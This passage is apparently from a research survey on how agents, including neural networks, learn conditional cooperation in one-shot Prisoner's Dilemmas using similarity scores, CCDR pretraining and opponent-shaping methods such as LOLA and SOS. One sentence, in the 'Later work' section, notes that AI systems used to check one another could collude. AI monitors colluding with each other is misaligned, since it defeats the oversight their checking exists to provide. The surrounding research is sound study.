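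A second qualification comes from an unsolved problem in logic. DBot cooperates with DupocBot because DupocBot defects against DefectBot. To prove that DBot will cooperate, DupocBot has to prove that its own search for a proof about DefectBot fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof fits within the allowed length. EBot raises the same problem. The results above assume that the proof does not fit. If it does, 959 of the 1,000 populations still reach full cooperation at full transparency, and full cooperation also prevails when transparency is high but partial. But there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher caution levels, cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps above them where full cooperation is impossible.

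The thresholds are better evidence that transparency can matter than of how much is needed, because the same amount of information had different effects depending on which programs it distinguished. At 10% transparency and a caution of 0.5, the syntactic measure supported full cooperation but the behavioural one did not. At 70% transparency and a caution of 0.9, only the behavioural measure supported it.

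Cooperation can fail even when agents see most of the information about each other's programs. Suppose there are 64 tags, and each can go with any of four rules: always cooperate, always defect, cooperate only with one's own tag, or cooperate only with other tags. This gives 256 possible programs, or 8 bits of uncertainty. Seeing the opponent's tag removes 6 of those bits, a transparency level of 75%. Yet each tag comes with both an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector, so both players have undetectable deviations, and mutual defection is the only pure equilibrium outcome. Adding more tags would bring the transparency level arbitrarily close to 100% without changing this outcome. By contrast, the score used in the folk theorem supports cooperation with one bit.

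Replicator dynamics also gave cooperation a head start that learners don't have, because the starting populations already contained a finished DupocBot, with an average share of one eighth. When Duclaux and colleagues added two programs at full transparency, one of which cooperates with everyone except DupocBot, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell from 100% to 97.5%. In most of the rest, DupocBot had become so rare that it almost never met a copy of itself, and the population was still defecting when the simulation ended. Two randomly initialised neural networks start in a worse position, because neither contains a conditional cooperator.

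## Best-response training after practice against copies

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether ordinary gradient training can teach two neural networks to cooperate conditionally when they see only a score for how different they are from each other. Networks that started from random parameters learned to defect. Networks that first practised against copies of themselves and against random opponents usually learned to cooperate partially, and they kept doing so while each trained selfishly against the other.

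### A dilemma in which cooperating takes skill

In the plain Prisoner's Dilemma, a network can cooperate by raising a single output. Oesterheld and colleagues wanted a game in which cooperation is harder to learn and exact best responses are infeasible. They designed a new one-shot game, the high-dimensional Prisoner's Dilemma, because most of the complex dilemmas that researchers usually train agents on involve repeated play or some other reason to cooperate.

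In this game, an action is a function that turns ten numbers into three. Two fixed functions, f_C and f_D, stand for full cooperation and full defection. Each of the three outputs of f_C is the sine of a sum of randomly chosen inputs, such as sin(x₁ + x₄ + x₉), and f_D has the same form with different random choices. A player cooperates more the closer its function comes to f_C, and defects more the closer it comes to f_D. (With only one input and one output, each function would be a curve on a graph, and the area between two curves would measure how far apart they are.)

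Write D(f, g) for the distance between the outputs of two functions, averaged over 50 fixed inputs. Player 1's payoff is

−[D(f₁, f_D) + G × D(f₂, f_C)] / D(f_C, f_D).

Oesterheld and colleagues set G = 5. If both players use f_C, each gets −1, and if both use f_D, each gets −5. If one uses f_D and the other uses f_C, the first gets 0 and the second gets −6. All four payoffs are 6 lower than those of the cap story with G = 5, so the incentives are the same. If a player moves a tenth of the way from f_C to f_D, that player gains 0.1 and the other player loses 0.5. When the players have no information about each other, the only equilibrium is for both to use f_D.

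Most functions are close to neither target. A newly initialised network therefore has to learn even to defect.

### How the score compares two networks

Each policy is a network with three hidden layers of 100, 50 and 50 units and just under 9,000 parameters. It takes eleven inputs, the difference score and the ten numbers, and returns three outputs. With the score fixed, the network is an action in the game, and a different score can produce a different action.

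The score comes from a direct comparison of outputs.

1. The experimenters fix 50 test cases in advance. Each consists of a made-up score between 0 and 0.2 and one of the 50 inputs that determine the payoffs.
2. Both networks process every test case.
3. The distance between their outputs, averaged over the 50 cases, is the difference between the networks.
4. Each player receives this average plus its own random noise of between 0 and 0.1.

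The made-up scores avoid a circle. A network needs a score before it can act, and the score depends on how the networks act.

This is about as helpful a score as a designer could provide. It compares how the networks play this game on the same inputs that determine their payoffs. It also changes gradually with a network's parameters, so a gradient learner can learn from it, unlike with the exact-match program. But it measures only how alike the networks are, so two networks that both use f_D get a low score, just as two cooperators do.

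### The training procedure

Oesterheld and colleagues' version of alternating best-response training had five steps.

1. Freeze player 2's network.
2. Compute the gradient of player 1's payoff with respect to player 1's parameters.
3. Take a step in that direction, with a learning rate drawn at random between 0 and 0.00003.
4. Keep the new parameters if player 1's payoff is at least as high as before. Otherwise, restore the old ones.
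5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until player 1 has tried 1,000 steps, then swap roles.

Each player gets 1,000 turns, for a total of a million attempted steps. The learning rate is random because a failed step would fail again if the learner repeated it exactly.

Player 1's parameters affect its payoff by determining how player 1 acts and by changing the score, which changes how player 2's frozen network responds. The gradient includes both effects but doesn't account for player 2's later learning.

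The opponent stays fixed while the learner trains, and the learner rejects any step that lowers its payoff, so the networks can't keep overshooting each other as the simultaneous learners did in the threshold example.

The policies are limited to a single number only during play. The training procedure uses full information, because computing the exact gradient requires the payoff formula and the parameters of both networks. Two companies that kept their models secret from each other could not train this way.

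### The bootstrapping problem

As a control, Oesterheld and colleagues ran this procedure on 26 pairs of randomly initialised networks. The average payoff was −5.257, slightly worse than mutual defection, probably because the networks had learned to defect without matching f_D exactly. At least one player finished below −5 in every run. Only two of the 52 players finished above −5, at −4.997 and −4.554.

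This happened even though the game has cooperative equilibria. A policy that cooperates with similar opponents and defects against different ones can be the unique best response to itself, but selfish training gives neither player an incentive to adopt such a policy first. Suppose player 2's network doesn't yet reward similarity. Player 1 then can't gain anything by being similar, and any network that outputs f_D at the scores it receives is a best response. Its behavior at other scores doesn't affect its payoff, so training doesn't push that part of the policy in any direction. Player 2 then faces the same situation, because player 1 doesn't reward similarity either. Oesterheld and colleagues call this a bootstrapping problem.

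A randomly initialized network is very unlikely to succeed by luck, because it would have to come close to f_C, a complicated function, at low scores but not at high ones. Its output does vary a little with the score, but in no useful direction.

Once both networks defect, they are alike and receive low scores. If one began to cooperate at low scores, it would be cooperating with a defector. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld made the general point that training mostly makes agents good at responding to their environment, and that an agent can excel at this and still end up in a bad equilibrium.

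### Practice against copies and random opponents

Oesterheld and colleagues' remedy is a pretraining method called "Cooperate against Copies and Defect against Random", or CCDR. Each network first trains on its own, without meeting its eventual opponent, to maximise

V(π, π) + V(π, ρ),

where V is the first policy's payoff in a version of the game without noise. The first term is the network's payoff against an exact copy of itself, and the second is its payoff against a network ρ with random parameters.

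In the first term, any change to the parameters changes both copies. If a network and its copy both move a fraction c of the way from f_D to f_C, each gets −5 + 4c, so the payoff rises with cooperation. Against a frozen opponent whose behavior did not depend on the score, the same change would lower the network's payoff by c. Training against a copy removes the dilemma because the network can no longer defect while its opponent cooperates.

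In the second term, the opponent's reaction to the score is arbitrary, so defecting is generally the network's best option. This doesn't conflict with the first aim, because an exact copy produces a score of 0 and a random network nearly always produces a higher one. A single network can therefore learn f_C at a score of 0 and f_D at the scores random opponents produce.

The objective rewards only high payoffs in two situations, with no separate reward for cooperation. The method's name describes the result that Oesterheld and colleagues expected in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. The method can be applied to any symmetric game, though the result may be less attractive. In the dilemma that contains a game of Chicken, for example, two copies do best by daring a third of the time and swerving otherwise, which gives each an average payoff of 1.33. If one dared and the other swerved, they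 would average 2.

Pretraining takes only 100 steps with Adam, a standard refinement of gradient ascent. Each step averages the payoff over 100 random opponents.

In all 28 runs with pretraining, the resulting policies cooperated at low scores and moved gradually towards defection as the score rose. The objective doesn't require this gradual change, because it covers only a score of 0 and the scores that random opponents produce. The policies presumably changed gradually between those scores because a network's output tends to vary smoothly with its input. The gradual change was fortunate, since a policy that stopped cooperating at the slightest difference would have been close to the exact-match program.

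The game's single cooperative target also helped. The two networks in a pair were pretrained separately, but both learned to approximate the same f_C, so they were similar when they met. In a game with several equally good ways to cooperate, each network might learn a different one and then treat the other as dissimilar.

### Why a gradual policy can be an equilibrium

CCDR doesn't train for stability, so it isn't obvious that these policies should survive selfish training. Oesterheld and colleagues examine a toy version in Proposition 25 of *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*. The base game is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma again, and both principals submit a policy that cooperates with probability

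max(1 − x/a, 0)

when the score is x. Cooperation falls in a straight line from 100% at a score of 0 to nothing at a score of a, so a smaller a means a steeper policy. The score is the average gap between the two policies' cooperation probabilities, taken over all scores from 0 to K, plus uniform noise between 0 and ε. The proposition assumes that a and K are both greater than ε.

If player 1 changes its policy so that the average gap becomes Δ, both scores rise by Δ. Player 2 then cooperates Δ/a less, which reduces player 1's payoff by G × Δ/a.

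Player 1 saves on its own cooperation in two ways. The rise in its own score lowers its cooperation by Δ/a, as it does for player 2. The change in its policy lowers it further, and player 1 does best to put the whole change where it counts, at the scores between Δ and Δ + ε that it will actually receive. This lowers its cooperation by another KΔ/ε. The deviation fails to pay if

Δ/a + KΔ/ε ≤ G × Δ/a,

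which simplifies to

1 + aK/ε ≤ G.

The table gives an example with G = 5, ε = 0.1 and K = 0.5, where player 1 deviates by Δ = 0.01.

| a | Cooperation if nobody deviates | Gain from deviating | Loss from deviating | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 75% | 0.100 | 0.250 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 90% | 0.070 | 0.100 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 94% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | Yes, barely |
| 1.0 | 95% | 0.060 | 0.050 | No |

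A flatter policy cooperates more, because noise in the score triggers less defection. But if the policy is too flat, it reacts so weakly that the opponent gains by defecting more.

The proof considers only small deviations, which isn't always enough. Suppose K is 0.2 and a is 1, with G and ε as before. The condition holds, since 1 + 2 is less than 5. But player 1 can submit a policy that matches player 2's at scores below 0.15, cooperates much less between 0.15 and 0.2, and always defects above 0.2. If the average gap is 0.15, player 1 receives scores between 0.15 and 0.25. Half of these are above 0.2, where the comparison doesn't look and defection is free. Player 1 gets 4.89, compared with 4.80 if it hadn't deviated. The condition is therefore reliable only if the comparison covers a wide enough range of scores. (The test cases in the experiment also stop at 0.2, so a similar loophole may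 exist there.)

### Results after pretraining

Oesterheld and colleagues then gave the 28 pretrained pairs the same alternating training as the control group. In 26 pairs, both players finished with a higher payoff than mutual defection gives.

| | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of networks | 26 | 28 |
| Pairs in which both players beat mutual defection | 0 | 26 |
| Average payoff | −5.257 | −2.77 |
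| Standard deviation of payoffs | 0.20 | 1.19 |

The difference in success rates is far too large to be due to chance. The amount of cooperation that survived is less impressive, since the average payoff of −2.77 is what two players would get if each went about 56% of the way from f_D to f_C. Results varied widely between runs, and the 26 successful runs include some weak cases, the lowest with a payoff of −4.854, which is barely better than mutual defection.

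The final payoffs of the two players in a pair differed by only 0.04 on average. This is consistent with the equal-payoff theorem, although that theorem covers threshold policies rather than networks.

To check whether these end points were equilibria, Oesterheld and colleagues took each final network, changed all its parameters slightly at random, and tested whether the changed network did better against the same opponent. They did this 10,000 times per network. In 25 of the 26 successful runs, no change helped either player. In the remaining run, three changes to one network helped. Before the alternating training, nearly half of such changes helped, so the pretrained policies were far from an equilibrium and the later training stabilised them.

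This is good evidence that the networks hadn't run out of training time. It is weaker evidence of a true equilibrium, because small random changes can't reveal a larger deviation like the one in the toy model. They may also miss some small improvements. Where two networks give the same output, the distance between them has a sharp corner, so almost any random change makes them less alike and lowers the payoff. A carefully chosen change could still raise the payoff if it kept the networks alike where that mattered.

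On a laptop processor from 2020, pretraining took about 30 seconds per network, and the alternating training took about three hours per pair.

### Why so much cooperation disappeared

After pretraining, the two networks cooperated almost fully. They unlearned much of this cooperation soon after they began training against each other, and many of the final policies cooperated only a little even at low scores.

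Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that pretraining sometimes makes the policies too flat, so that they cooperate with opponents who are too different. As the table above shows, a flat policy gives the opponent a reason to defect a little more, and training against it leads the opponent to do so. Cooperation may then fail to return for the same reason as in the threshold example, where a player who moved up alone would do worse, but nobody has mapped the equilibria of the networks' game.

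Practising against random networks probably produces flat policies. A random network uses neither f_C nor f_D, so it is easy to tell apart from a copy. A policy needs to guard against a trained network that closely resembles it but defects slightly more. Pretraining includes no such opponent, so the policy never learns how sharply to react to one.

In other games, random opponents could be misleading because, as Oesterheld and colleagues note, the best response to a random opponent often does poorly against a rational one. A chess player who had only faced random moves might learn crude attacks that any competent opponent would punish. This problem doesn't arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defection is the right response to any opponent that doesn't react to the score.

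A better pretraining method might include opponents that are nearly copies but a little less cooperative. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, more generally, using training procedures that explicitly account for the incentives a policy creates for its opponent. They tried one such method, LOLA, in the same game. It sometimes produced cooperation without any pretraining, but much less reliably.

### How far the result reaches

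The experiment shows that simple gradient methods can find cooperation based on a difference score if they start in the right region, and that some of this cooperation withstands further selfish training. No one had shown this for general neural networks before. But the evidence comes from one artificial game, with one value of G and one network size. Oesterheld and colleagues chose the training settings partly based on earlier exploratory runs and describe the method's success as "moderately robust", so an untuned version would probably succeed less often than 26 times in 28.

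Both players also had the same pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when only one principal adopts the method. In principle, a pretrained opponent gives a randomly initialized network a reason to become similar. But that network would start at a high score, where no small change it made would stop the opponent from defecting, so a gradient learner might never lower its score.

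The experiment differs most from any application in how agents get the similarity score. The experimenters had both networks and could compare them on the inputs that mattered, whereas real agents would need a trusted mediator or some rougher evidence of similarity. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that it may be enough for agents to know that similar learning procedures produced their policies, but they did not test this.

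### Later work

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of this experiment or another attempt to train networks on a difference score in a one-shot dilemma. In the closest later training experiment, by Todorov and colleagues, learners also reached cooperation reliably only from a favourable start. Those learners had full access to each other's parameters, and Todorov and colleagues suggest partial or noisy transparency as future work.

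Other researchers have drawn on the theory or the score without the training. Duclaux and colleagues cite the difference game as a motivation for their model of partial transparency, but trained no networks. They also note that some safety methods rely on AI systems to check one another. Cooperation between those systems would be collusion, so a designer might want to limit what they can learn about each other. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tests language models that are already trained and does not train any to use a similarity score.

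A third line of work has agents learn about their opponents for themselves. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) trains agents in a repeated game against a mixed pool of other learners and simple fixed policies. The agents learn to identify an opponent from its play within an episode and adapt to it, which leaves them open to extortion. A new agent trained against one of them learns to take a larger share of the rewards by steering how it adapts. When two of these extorting agents then train against each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

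Two control experiments bear on CCDR. In one, agents trained only against another learner, without the pool of simple opponents or any structured pretraining. They ended in mutual defection, as the networks of Oesterheld and colleagues did without practice. In the other, each agent was told at the start whom it was facing, through either the parameters of a simple opponent or a label if the opponent was a learner. These agents also ended in mutual defection. They no longer needed to infer anything from play, and in this setup that inference was what made cooperation worthwhile. More information about the opponent can therefore hinder learning if it replaces such inference. This mechanism needs repeated rounds, so the finding isn't direct evidence against using a difference score in a one-shot game.

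*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) drops the supplied score in a different way. In its theory, an agent is uncertain about its own policy as well as the policies of others, and its beliefs about them are linked, so its own action is evidence about what a similar agent is doing at the same moment. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, report that agents built on foundation models consistently settled into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they planned in this way. According to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, these agents judge similarity from full records of earlier play, either with each other or against the same third parties. A network trained with CCDR cooperates because a change in its policy would change the score its opponent sees, whereas these agents cooperate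 because they treat their own decision as a prediction of their partner's.

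## Learners that anticipate how the opponent will learn

CCDR pretraining gives two networks a good starting point, after which they train selfishly. Opponent shaping changes the training itself. The learner predicts how its own parameters will affect the opponent's next learning step and adjusts them so that this step benefits the learner.

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, anticipating how the opponent will learn works very well for small policies that can predict each other, but much less reliably for neural networks that receive only a difference score.

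### The three parts of the LOLA gradient

Foerster and colleagues designed LOLA ("Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness") for repeated games, where pairs of LOLA learners played tit-for-tat (start by cooperating, then copy the opponent's last move) 81% of the time, compared with 21% for naive learners.

A naive learner raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its payoff against the opponent's current parameters. A LOLA learner raises

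V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the step it expects the opponent to take next. It assumes that the opponent is a naive learner, so Δθ₂ is η times the slope of the opponent's payoff in θ₂. The number η is the assumed learning rate, which can differ from the real one, δ.

The derivative ∂V₁/∂θ₂ is the slope of player 1's payoff in θ₂, and ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ is how fast the slope of player 2's payoff in θ₂ changes as θ₁ rises. When each player has one parameter, the LOLA gradient is approximately the sum of three terms.

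- **Naive:** ∂V₁/∂θ₁. This is the usual gradient, which treats the opponent as fixed.
- **Anticipating:** η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₁/∂θ₁∂θ₂. The opponent is about to move, and this term corrects player 1's slope for where the opponent will be.
- **Shaping:** η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂. Player 1's parameters affect which way the opponent moves, and this term favours parameters that make the opponent's step more useful to player 1.

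Foerster and colleagues left out the anticipating term to focus on shaping. Hutter kept both terms and differentiated the full expression instead of using the approximation. Researchers call the full version exact LOLA and the approximate one first-order (or Taylor) LOLA.

In one of Hutter's warm-up examples, a one-shot game, a proposer divides $10 either fairly, at $5 each, or unfairly, keeping $8 and leaving the responder $2. The responder always accepts a fair split but may reject an unfair one, which leaves both with nothing. Suppose the proposer is fair half the time, the responder accepts unfair splits half the time, and η = 1. The responder's naive term is +0.25, because $2 is better than nothing. The anticipating term is −0.03. The shaping term is −0.50, because rejecting more unfair splits gives the proposer a stronger reason to learn to be fair. The sum is −0.28, so a LOLA responder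 learns to reject unfair splits more often, while a naive one learns to accept them more often.

The responder can gain from refusing offers only while the proposer is still learning. Once training stops, rejecting $2 loses the responder $2. A pair of LOLA learners that cooperate during training may therefore not be in equilibrium, and we have to check separately whether they are.

Shaping also requires that a player's parameter affect the opponent's slope. In the plain Prisoner's Dilemma, neither player's parameter does, so the anticipating and shaping terms are both zero and LOLA learners defect just as naive ones do. Both terms are also zero for the threshold policies of the difference game, except at the corners, because the payoffs are piecewise linear. First-order LOLA learners would therefore lower their thresholds exactly as naive learners do.

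### How SOS limits the shaping term

The shaping term doesn't vanish at an equilibrium, so LOLA learners can push each other away from a good outcome. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, illustrate this with two riders who face opposite ways on a tandem and pedal with forces x and y. In Hutter's version, the first rider's payoff is −(x + y)² + 2x and the second's is −(x + y)² + 2y. They do well if their forces nearly cancel, but each would rather be the one pedalling forwards. Naive learners settle where x + y = 1, with a total payoff of 0. Two LOLA learners with η = 0.1 settle where x + y is about 1.31, with a total payoff of −0.82. Each pushes harder because it expects the other to give way, which Letcher and colleagues call "arrogant" behaviour.

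Their remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), multiplies the shaping term by a factor p between 0 and 1. The learner recalculates p at every step, and two rules limit its value.

1. Add the naive and anticipating terms to get what Letcher and colleagues call the LookAhead gradient. If the shaping term points broadly the same way, p can be 1. If it points against the LookAhead gradient, p must be small enough that the shaping term cancels no more than a set share of it (half, in Hutter's experiments).
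2. If the naive gradient is very short, p can be at most the square of its length. Shaping therefore fades out near points where naive learners would stop.

With these rules, SOS provably converges to stable fixed points if it starts close enough and takes small enough steps. The rules also remove some of LOLA's bargaining power. The responder in the $10 game has only one parameter, so the first rule prevents the shaping term from reversing the direction of the responder's learning, and an SOS responder always learns to accept more.

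When Hutter matched LOLA and SOS learners in the tandem game, two SOS learners did better than two LOLA learners, but a LOLA learner exploited an SOS learner. LOLA was the better choice for each principal whatever the other chose, so the choice of learning rule was itself a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Policies with four probabilities

Hutter's main experiment gives each policy a prediction of how the opponent will act against it. The opponent's action may depend on a prediction too, and so on without end. To stop this regress, every policy must answer independently of the opponent with probability at least 0.001. Four probabilities describe a policy completely:

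- s, the probability of basing the action on a prediction (at most 0.999);
- u, the probability of cooperating when it answers independently;
- k, the probability of cooperating when it predicts cooperation;
- m, the probability of cooperating when it predicts defection.

The simulating program from the section on full transparency has s close to 1, u = k = 1 and m = 0. A policy that always defects is also available, which is not the case in the model of Todorov and colleagues.

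The payoffs are the usual G = 3 payoffs multiplied by ten, from 0 for a lone cooperator to 40 for a lone defector. The agents update their parameters after each one-shot game and keep no record of earlier games.

Hutter adds up the endless chain of predictions exactly. With two actions, the result is the same as solving

c₁ = (1 − s₁)u₁ + s₁[k₁c₂ + m₁(1 − c₂)]

together with the matching equation for c₂. Player 2's cooperation therefore rises in a straight line with player 1's, at the rate

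r₂ = s₂(k₂ − m₂).

This is the reaction rate r from the first section, so player 1 gains by cooperating more if r₂ is above 1/G, which is one third here. If both policies have u = k = 1, they always cooperate with each other, and the pair is an equilibrium as long as both reaction rates are at least one third. A much wider range of policies meets this condition than satisfies an exact-match program, which accepts only a single setting. For example, a policy that predicts its opponent 70% of the time and forgives half of all predicted defections has a reaction rate of 0.35, just above one third.

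### Why naive learners lose cooperation

Naive learners don't reach this target from a random start. Hutter started all four probabilities near 50%, where k and m are about equal and the reaction rates are close to zero. Each learner therefore gains by lowering u, k and m, and both end up defecting.

Hutter then tried a much better starting point, close to the simulating program, with s, u and k at about 95% and m at about 5%. Naive learners reached high levels of cooperation at first, but cooperation began to decline after a few hundred steps.

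The equation for c₁ explains the decline. Both reaction rates start at about 0.86, so each learner gains by making itself more cooperative, and a naive learner adjusts every parameter in that direction. It raises m, because forgiving a predicted defection makes it cooperate more. It also lowers s, because at the start an independent answer is cooperative 95% of the time, while an answer based on a prediction is cooperative only 64% of the time, since errors build up along the chain. Both changes move the learner towards unconditional cooperation and reduce its reaction rate. Once that rate falls below one third, the opponent gains by defecting.

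The naive gradient does not counteract this, because it leaves out the benefit of keeping the opponent cooperative in later steps. In Hutter's runs, LOLA learners from the same starting point kept s close to 1 and cooperated throughout the 1,000 steps.

### Why LOLA learners find it from scratch

LOLA also works without the favourable start. If all four probabilities are 50% and η = 1, the three terms give the following slopes, to first order, for the parameters behind each probability.

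| Probability | Naive | Anticipating | Shaping | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u (answering independently) | −1.25 | 0 | 0 | −1.25 |
| k (after predicted cooperation) | −0.63 | +0.29 | +2.64 | +2.30 |
| m (after predicted defection) | −0.63 | −0.29 | −2.64 | −3.55 |
| s (using a prediction) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The naive term lowers cooperation everywhere. The shaping term raises k and lowers m, which increases the reaction rate. So a LOLA learner at first becomes less cooperative when it answers independently and more conditional when it responds. Once the reaction rates rise past one third, each player does better by cooperating.

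The shaping term grows with η. If η is below about 0.21, the term is too small to make k rise at the start. This fits Hutter's finding that learners with a very small η behave like naive learners and defect.

Hutter kept the real learning rate at 1 and tried seven values of η from 0.1 to 100, with 100 runs of 1,000 steps each. Cooperation became more likely as η rose and was almost guaranteed at about η = 3. At higher values it was still the most common outcome, but less reliable. The average payoff of two LOLA learners was 28.80 at η = 1, 29.79 at η = 3 and 23.89 at η = 30, compared with 30 for full cooperation. When η is too large, the learner relies on a prediction that extrapolates too far from the opponent's current direction.

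SOS learners gave similar results, though two of them averaged only 26.98 at η = 1. At the starting point in the table, the shaping term points in broadly the same direction as the other two terms combined, so the first SOS rule leaves it at full strength.

At η = 1, both learners ended with k close to 1, but they took on different roles instead of converging to two copies of the simulating program. The one that earned slightly more (29.19 on average) often defected when it answered independently. The other (28.74) answered independently more often and forgave a good share of predicted defections. Payoffs were still fluctuating after 200 steps, which Hutter takes as a sign that the learners were still trying to exploit each other.

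A principal who gave its agent a higher η gained no advantage. When a LOLA learner with η = 3 met one with η = 1, the first averaged 29.37 and the second 29.55, a difference well within the margin of error. Among the learners Hutter tested, η = 3 was close to the best choice against every opponent.

These are strong results for a one-shot dilemma, but the setup made learning much easier. Each policy already had the form of a conditional cooperator, with only four numbers left to learn, and the predictions were exact.

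### Exploitation and disaster in Chicken

Hutter ran the same experiment on Chicken, where each driver can swerve or go straight. The payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, except that drivers who both go straight get −30 each, so swerving is now the best response to an opponent who goes straight.

Naive learners avoid the crash because one learns to go straight and the other to swerve. Small differences in their starting parameters determine which one swerves. They get 40 and 0, an average of 20.

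Opponent shaping turns this into a contest. The table lists average payoffs over 100 runs for pairs of LOLA learners.

| First learner's η | Second learner's η | First learner's payoff | Second learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9.80 | 33.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 39.99 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 10 | 39.39 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 30 | 9.83 | 29.43 |

A moderately higher η helps against a learner with η = 1, but a much higher one hurts badly. A learner with η = 3 did better than any of the others it met, but two such learners averaged 21.17 each against one another, hardly more than naive learners get. SOS also produced exploitation, and a learner with η = 1 earned nothing against one with η = 3.

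In Hutter's examples, the winning SOS learner stops predicting its opponent and always goes straight. The opponent then has to swerve or crash. A similar commitment would not work in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the best response to a player who always defects is to defect as well.

The first-order versions of LOLA and SOS with a large η did worst. Both learners went straight and got −30 each, because each updated as if the other would swerve. SOS was meant to prevent arrogant behaviour, but its first rule keeps the learner's update aligned with the LookAhead gradient, which can itself be wrong. When both drivers are going straight, the naive gradient favours swerving, but the LookAhead gradient with a large η favours going straight because it is calculated as if the opponent were about to swerve.

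Predicting the opponent's learning helps most when there is only one good outcome to steer them towards. When two outcomes are stable and each player prefers a different one, each tries to steer the other towards their own preference, and the result can be worse than if neither had tried.

### LOLA in the difference game

To test whether shaping could solve the bootstrapping problem, Oesterheld and colleagues tried LOLA on the harder, high-dimensional Prisoner's Dilemma, using networks without CCDR pretraining.

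They chose the learning rate and the look-ahead rate (the assumed learning rate, η) from eight values between 0.0003 and 1, and tested both exact and Taylor LOLA. For each of the 128 settings (8 × 8 × 2), they trained five pairs of randomly initialised networks for 30,000 LOLA steps, then for up to 500 turns of alternating best-response training. The second phase tests whether cooperation survives when the players stop shaping each other and simply pursue their own payoffs.

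A run counted as a success if both players did better than the −5 they would get from mutual defection. Six settings succeeded in at least three of five runs after the LOLA phase, and two succeeded that often after best-response training. Oesterheld and colleagues then ran each of these 20 more times with new random seeds. In the table, a success is steady if both players also beat mutual defection over the last 5,000 LOLA steps. The counts come from the published version of *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*.

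| Measured after | Look-ahead rate | Learning rate | Version | Steady | Unsteady | Successes out of 20 | Average payoff in successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | 0.001 | 0.003 | Exact | 5 | 7 | 12 | −3.58 |
| LOLA | 0.0003 | 0.003 | Taylor | 3 | 7 | 10 | −4.30 |
| LOLA | 0.0003 | 0.003 | Exact | 4 | 3 | 7 | −4.51 |
| LOLA | 0.003 | 0.0003 | Exact | 5 | 1 | 6 | −4.52 |
| LOLA | 0.0003 | 0.001 | Taylor | 4 | 1 | 5 | −4.34 |
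| LOLA | 0.001 | 0.01 | Exact | 1 | 0 | 1 | −4.67 |
| Best-response training | 0.0003 | 0.003 | Taylor | 1 | 12 | 13 | −4.28 |
| Best-response training | 0.0003 | 0.003 | Exact | 3 | 9 | 12 | −4.34 |

LOLA can find cooperation from a random start, whereas alternating best-response training alone did so in none of 26 runs. But even LOLA's best setting worked in only 13 of 20 runs, compared with 26 of 28 for CCDR. The cooperation was also weak. Excluding failed runs, the average payoff was −4.28, only about 18% of the way from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. CCDR averaged −2.77 with failures included.

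In 12 of those 13 successes, the networks were not cooperating steadily at the end of the LOLA phase, and best-response training seems to have made their cooperation steady. In some other runs, LOLA ended with no mutual gain, and best-response training then reached an outcome slightly better than mutual defection. LOLA may therefore have worked partly as another form of pretraining, giving the networks a starting point from which selfish training could find some cooperation.

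When LOLA succeeded, the networks resembled those trained with CCDR and cooperated at low scores. At high scores they mostly played something far from both cooperation and defection, presumably because they had never been trained against random opponents.

### Sensitivity to the seed

The random seed, which sets the starting parameters, often mattered as much as the settings. In one of the clearest successes, with both rates at 0.001, the networks learned to cooperate, lost a little of this cooperation when best-response training began, and then settled well above mutual defection. The other four seeds failed with the same settings. One pair finished the LOLA phase at −4.986 and −4.928, a tiny gain that disappeared as soon as best-response training started. Another pair cooperated partially for a while but lost this cooperation before the LOLA phase ended. One setting that had worked in at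 least three of its first five runs worked in only one of the next 20.

Learning was also unstable within runs. Payoffs often changed by large amounts in a single step, and at times both players earned much less than they would have from mutual defection. Most of the successful runs were unstable in this way, so stopping a little earlier could have turned a success into a failure. LOLA could also unlearn cooperation.

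Two known weaknesses of LOLA probably contribute. The shaping term can push learners away from an equilibrium they have already reached, as in the tandem game. Each learner also assumes that the other is naive, so when both use LOLA, each mispredicts the other's next step. *COLA* (2022) calls this an inconsistency and proposes a corrected version of the method.

The difference score may add a third problem. The shaping term depends on how quickly slopes change, and slopes can change very abruptly near the point where the two networks' outputs coincide, because the distance between the outputs has a sharp corner there. The shaping term could therefore become erratic just as the networks become alike, which is when they would start to cooperate. Nobody has tested this explanation. Oesterheld and colleagues did not try SOS, which might have reduced the problem.

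Hutter's policies avoided most of these difficulties. Four numbers determined how they responded, and small changes to k and m clearly affected the opponent's incentives from the first step. Random networks hardly respond to the difference score.

### How much a shaping learner has to know

LOLA is still simple in that it takes gradient steps and standard software can compute the extra terms. The LOLA phase in the difference game took about 20 minutes on a laptop. But the learner has to know the opponent's parameters and payoff function, and roughly how the opponent learns. Alternating best-response training, as Oesterheld and colleagues ran it, also uses the opponent's parameters, but it needs only the learner's own payoffs and requires no assumption about how the opponent learns.

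Companies that keep their models secret from each other therefore can't use LOLA, just as they can't use that training. One company could run both learners itself and then deploy one of them, but the deployed network would have learned alongside a particular partner.

Several methods need less information, though their evidence comes from repeated games. Foerster and colleagues had LOLA learners estimate the opponent's policy from its observed actions. In a coin-collecting game where players cooperate by leaving coins of the other player's colour, about 60% of the coins these learners picked up were their own colour, compared with about 80% for learners with access to the opponent's real parameters. Errors in the estimate make the gradient noisier.

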